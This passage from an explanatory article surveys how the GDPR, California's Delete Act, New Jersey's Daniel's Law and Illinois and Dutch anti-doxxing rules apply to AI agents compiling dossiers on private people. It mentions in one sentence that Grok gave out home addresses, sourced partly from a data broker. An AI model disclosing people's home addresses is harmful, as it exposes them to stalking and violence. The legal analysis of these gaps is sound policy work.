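The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, can apply to all four steps. It covers almost anything an organization does with information about an identifiable person, and it has no general exception for public information. A company that compiles profiles needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't override.

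The company must also tell the person within a month that it has collected their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If its agent found the person's email address, the company would have trouble arguing that it couldn't contact them.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, including health, religion, political opinions and sex life. An organization may use sensitive facts that a person has clearly made public, but a cousin's post about the person's illness doesn't qualify. Inferences can count as sensitive too. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the CJEU held that the stricter rules cover publishing the name of a person's partner, because it can reveal the person's sexual orientation.

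Regulators have enforced the GDPR against Clearview AI, an American face-search company that collected public photos. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

The GDPR also requires EU countries to make exceptions for journalism where needed to protect free expression. A newspaper investigating a minister therefore has more freedom than a company profiling its customers.

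The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. The CJEU interpreted the same exemption narrowly under an earlier law. In 2003, it ruled against a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a public website. In 2014, it held that filming a public street with a home security camera was not a purely household activity.

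A man who has an agent investigate his former wife and keeps the dossier on his laptop might claim the exemption. The camera ruling suggests he could lose, because he is monitoring someone outside his home, but it doesn't settle the question for someone who only reads public pages. Even if he is exempt, the agent's provider is not. If he runs an open-weight agent himself, regulators have no provider to hold responsible.

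### California's Delete Act

California passed the Delete Act in 2023 to regulate data brokers, which it defines as businesses that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. In January 2026, the state opened a website where residents can send a single deletion request to all registered brokers. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. A broker can be fined $200 a day for each request it fails to carry out.

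Grok cited a data broker as the source of some of the home addresses it gave out, so deleting brokers' records could remove one of the easiest sources. But the law protects only Californians who make a request, and brokers may keep some information that comes from public government records. An agent may also find the same address elsewhere, such as on a running club's website.

The Delete Act regulates the sale of personal data, so it doesn't stop someone from using an agent to compile a dossier for their own use. It is unclear whether a company becomes a data broker by selling access to an agent that looks people up.

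### Anti-doxxing laws

Most anti-doxxing laws apply only once someone shares the information. Since January 2024, victims in Illinois have been able to sue a person who publishes their personal details without consent and intends harm or recklessly risks it. The victim must also have suffered harm, such as a reasonable fear of injury.

New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that websites and businesses stop disclosing their home addresses. The state passed it in 2020 after a gunman went to a federal judge's home and killed her son. The judge said the gunman had compiled a dossier on her family. Removing the address from websites might make the home harder for an attacker like him to find, while a ban on publication wouldn't stop him because he doesn't need to publish anything.

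Dutch law also covers the search itself. Since January 2024, it has been a crime to obtain or spread someone's identifying details in order to frighten them. Police can therefore act before anyone publishes an address if they can prove that purpose, perhaps with a threatening message or chat history.

| Law | Collecting and compiling | Selling | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for organizations | covered | covered | covered |
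| GDPR, for private individuals | possibly exempt | covered | covered if anyone can see it |
| California's Delete Act | not covered for personal use | data brokers | not covered |
| Daniel's Law | not covered | protected officials' addresses | protected officials' addresses |
| Illinois law | not covered | covered if it risks harm | covered if it risks harm |
| Dutch law | obtaining details to frighten someone | covered with the same intent | covered with the same intent |

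None of the three state laws in the table would stop a person in the United States from using an agent to compile and keep a dossier on a private individual. Stalking laws may apply if the person then follows or threatens the individual, but by then the person already has the individual's address.
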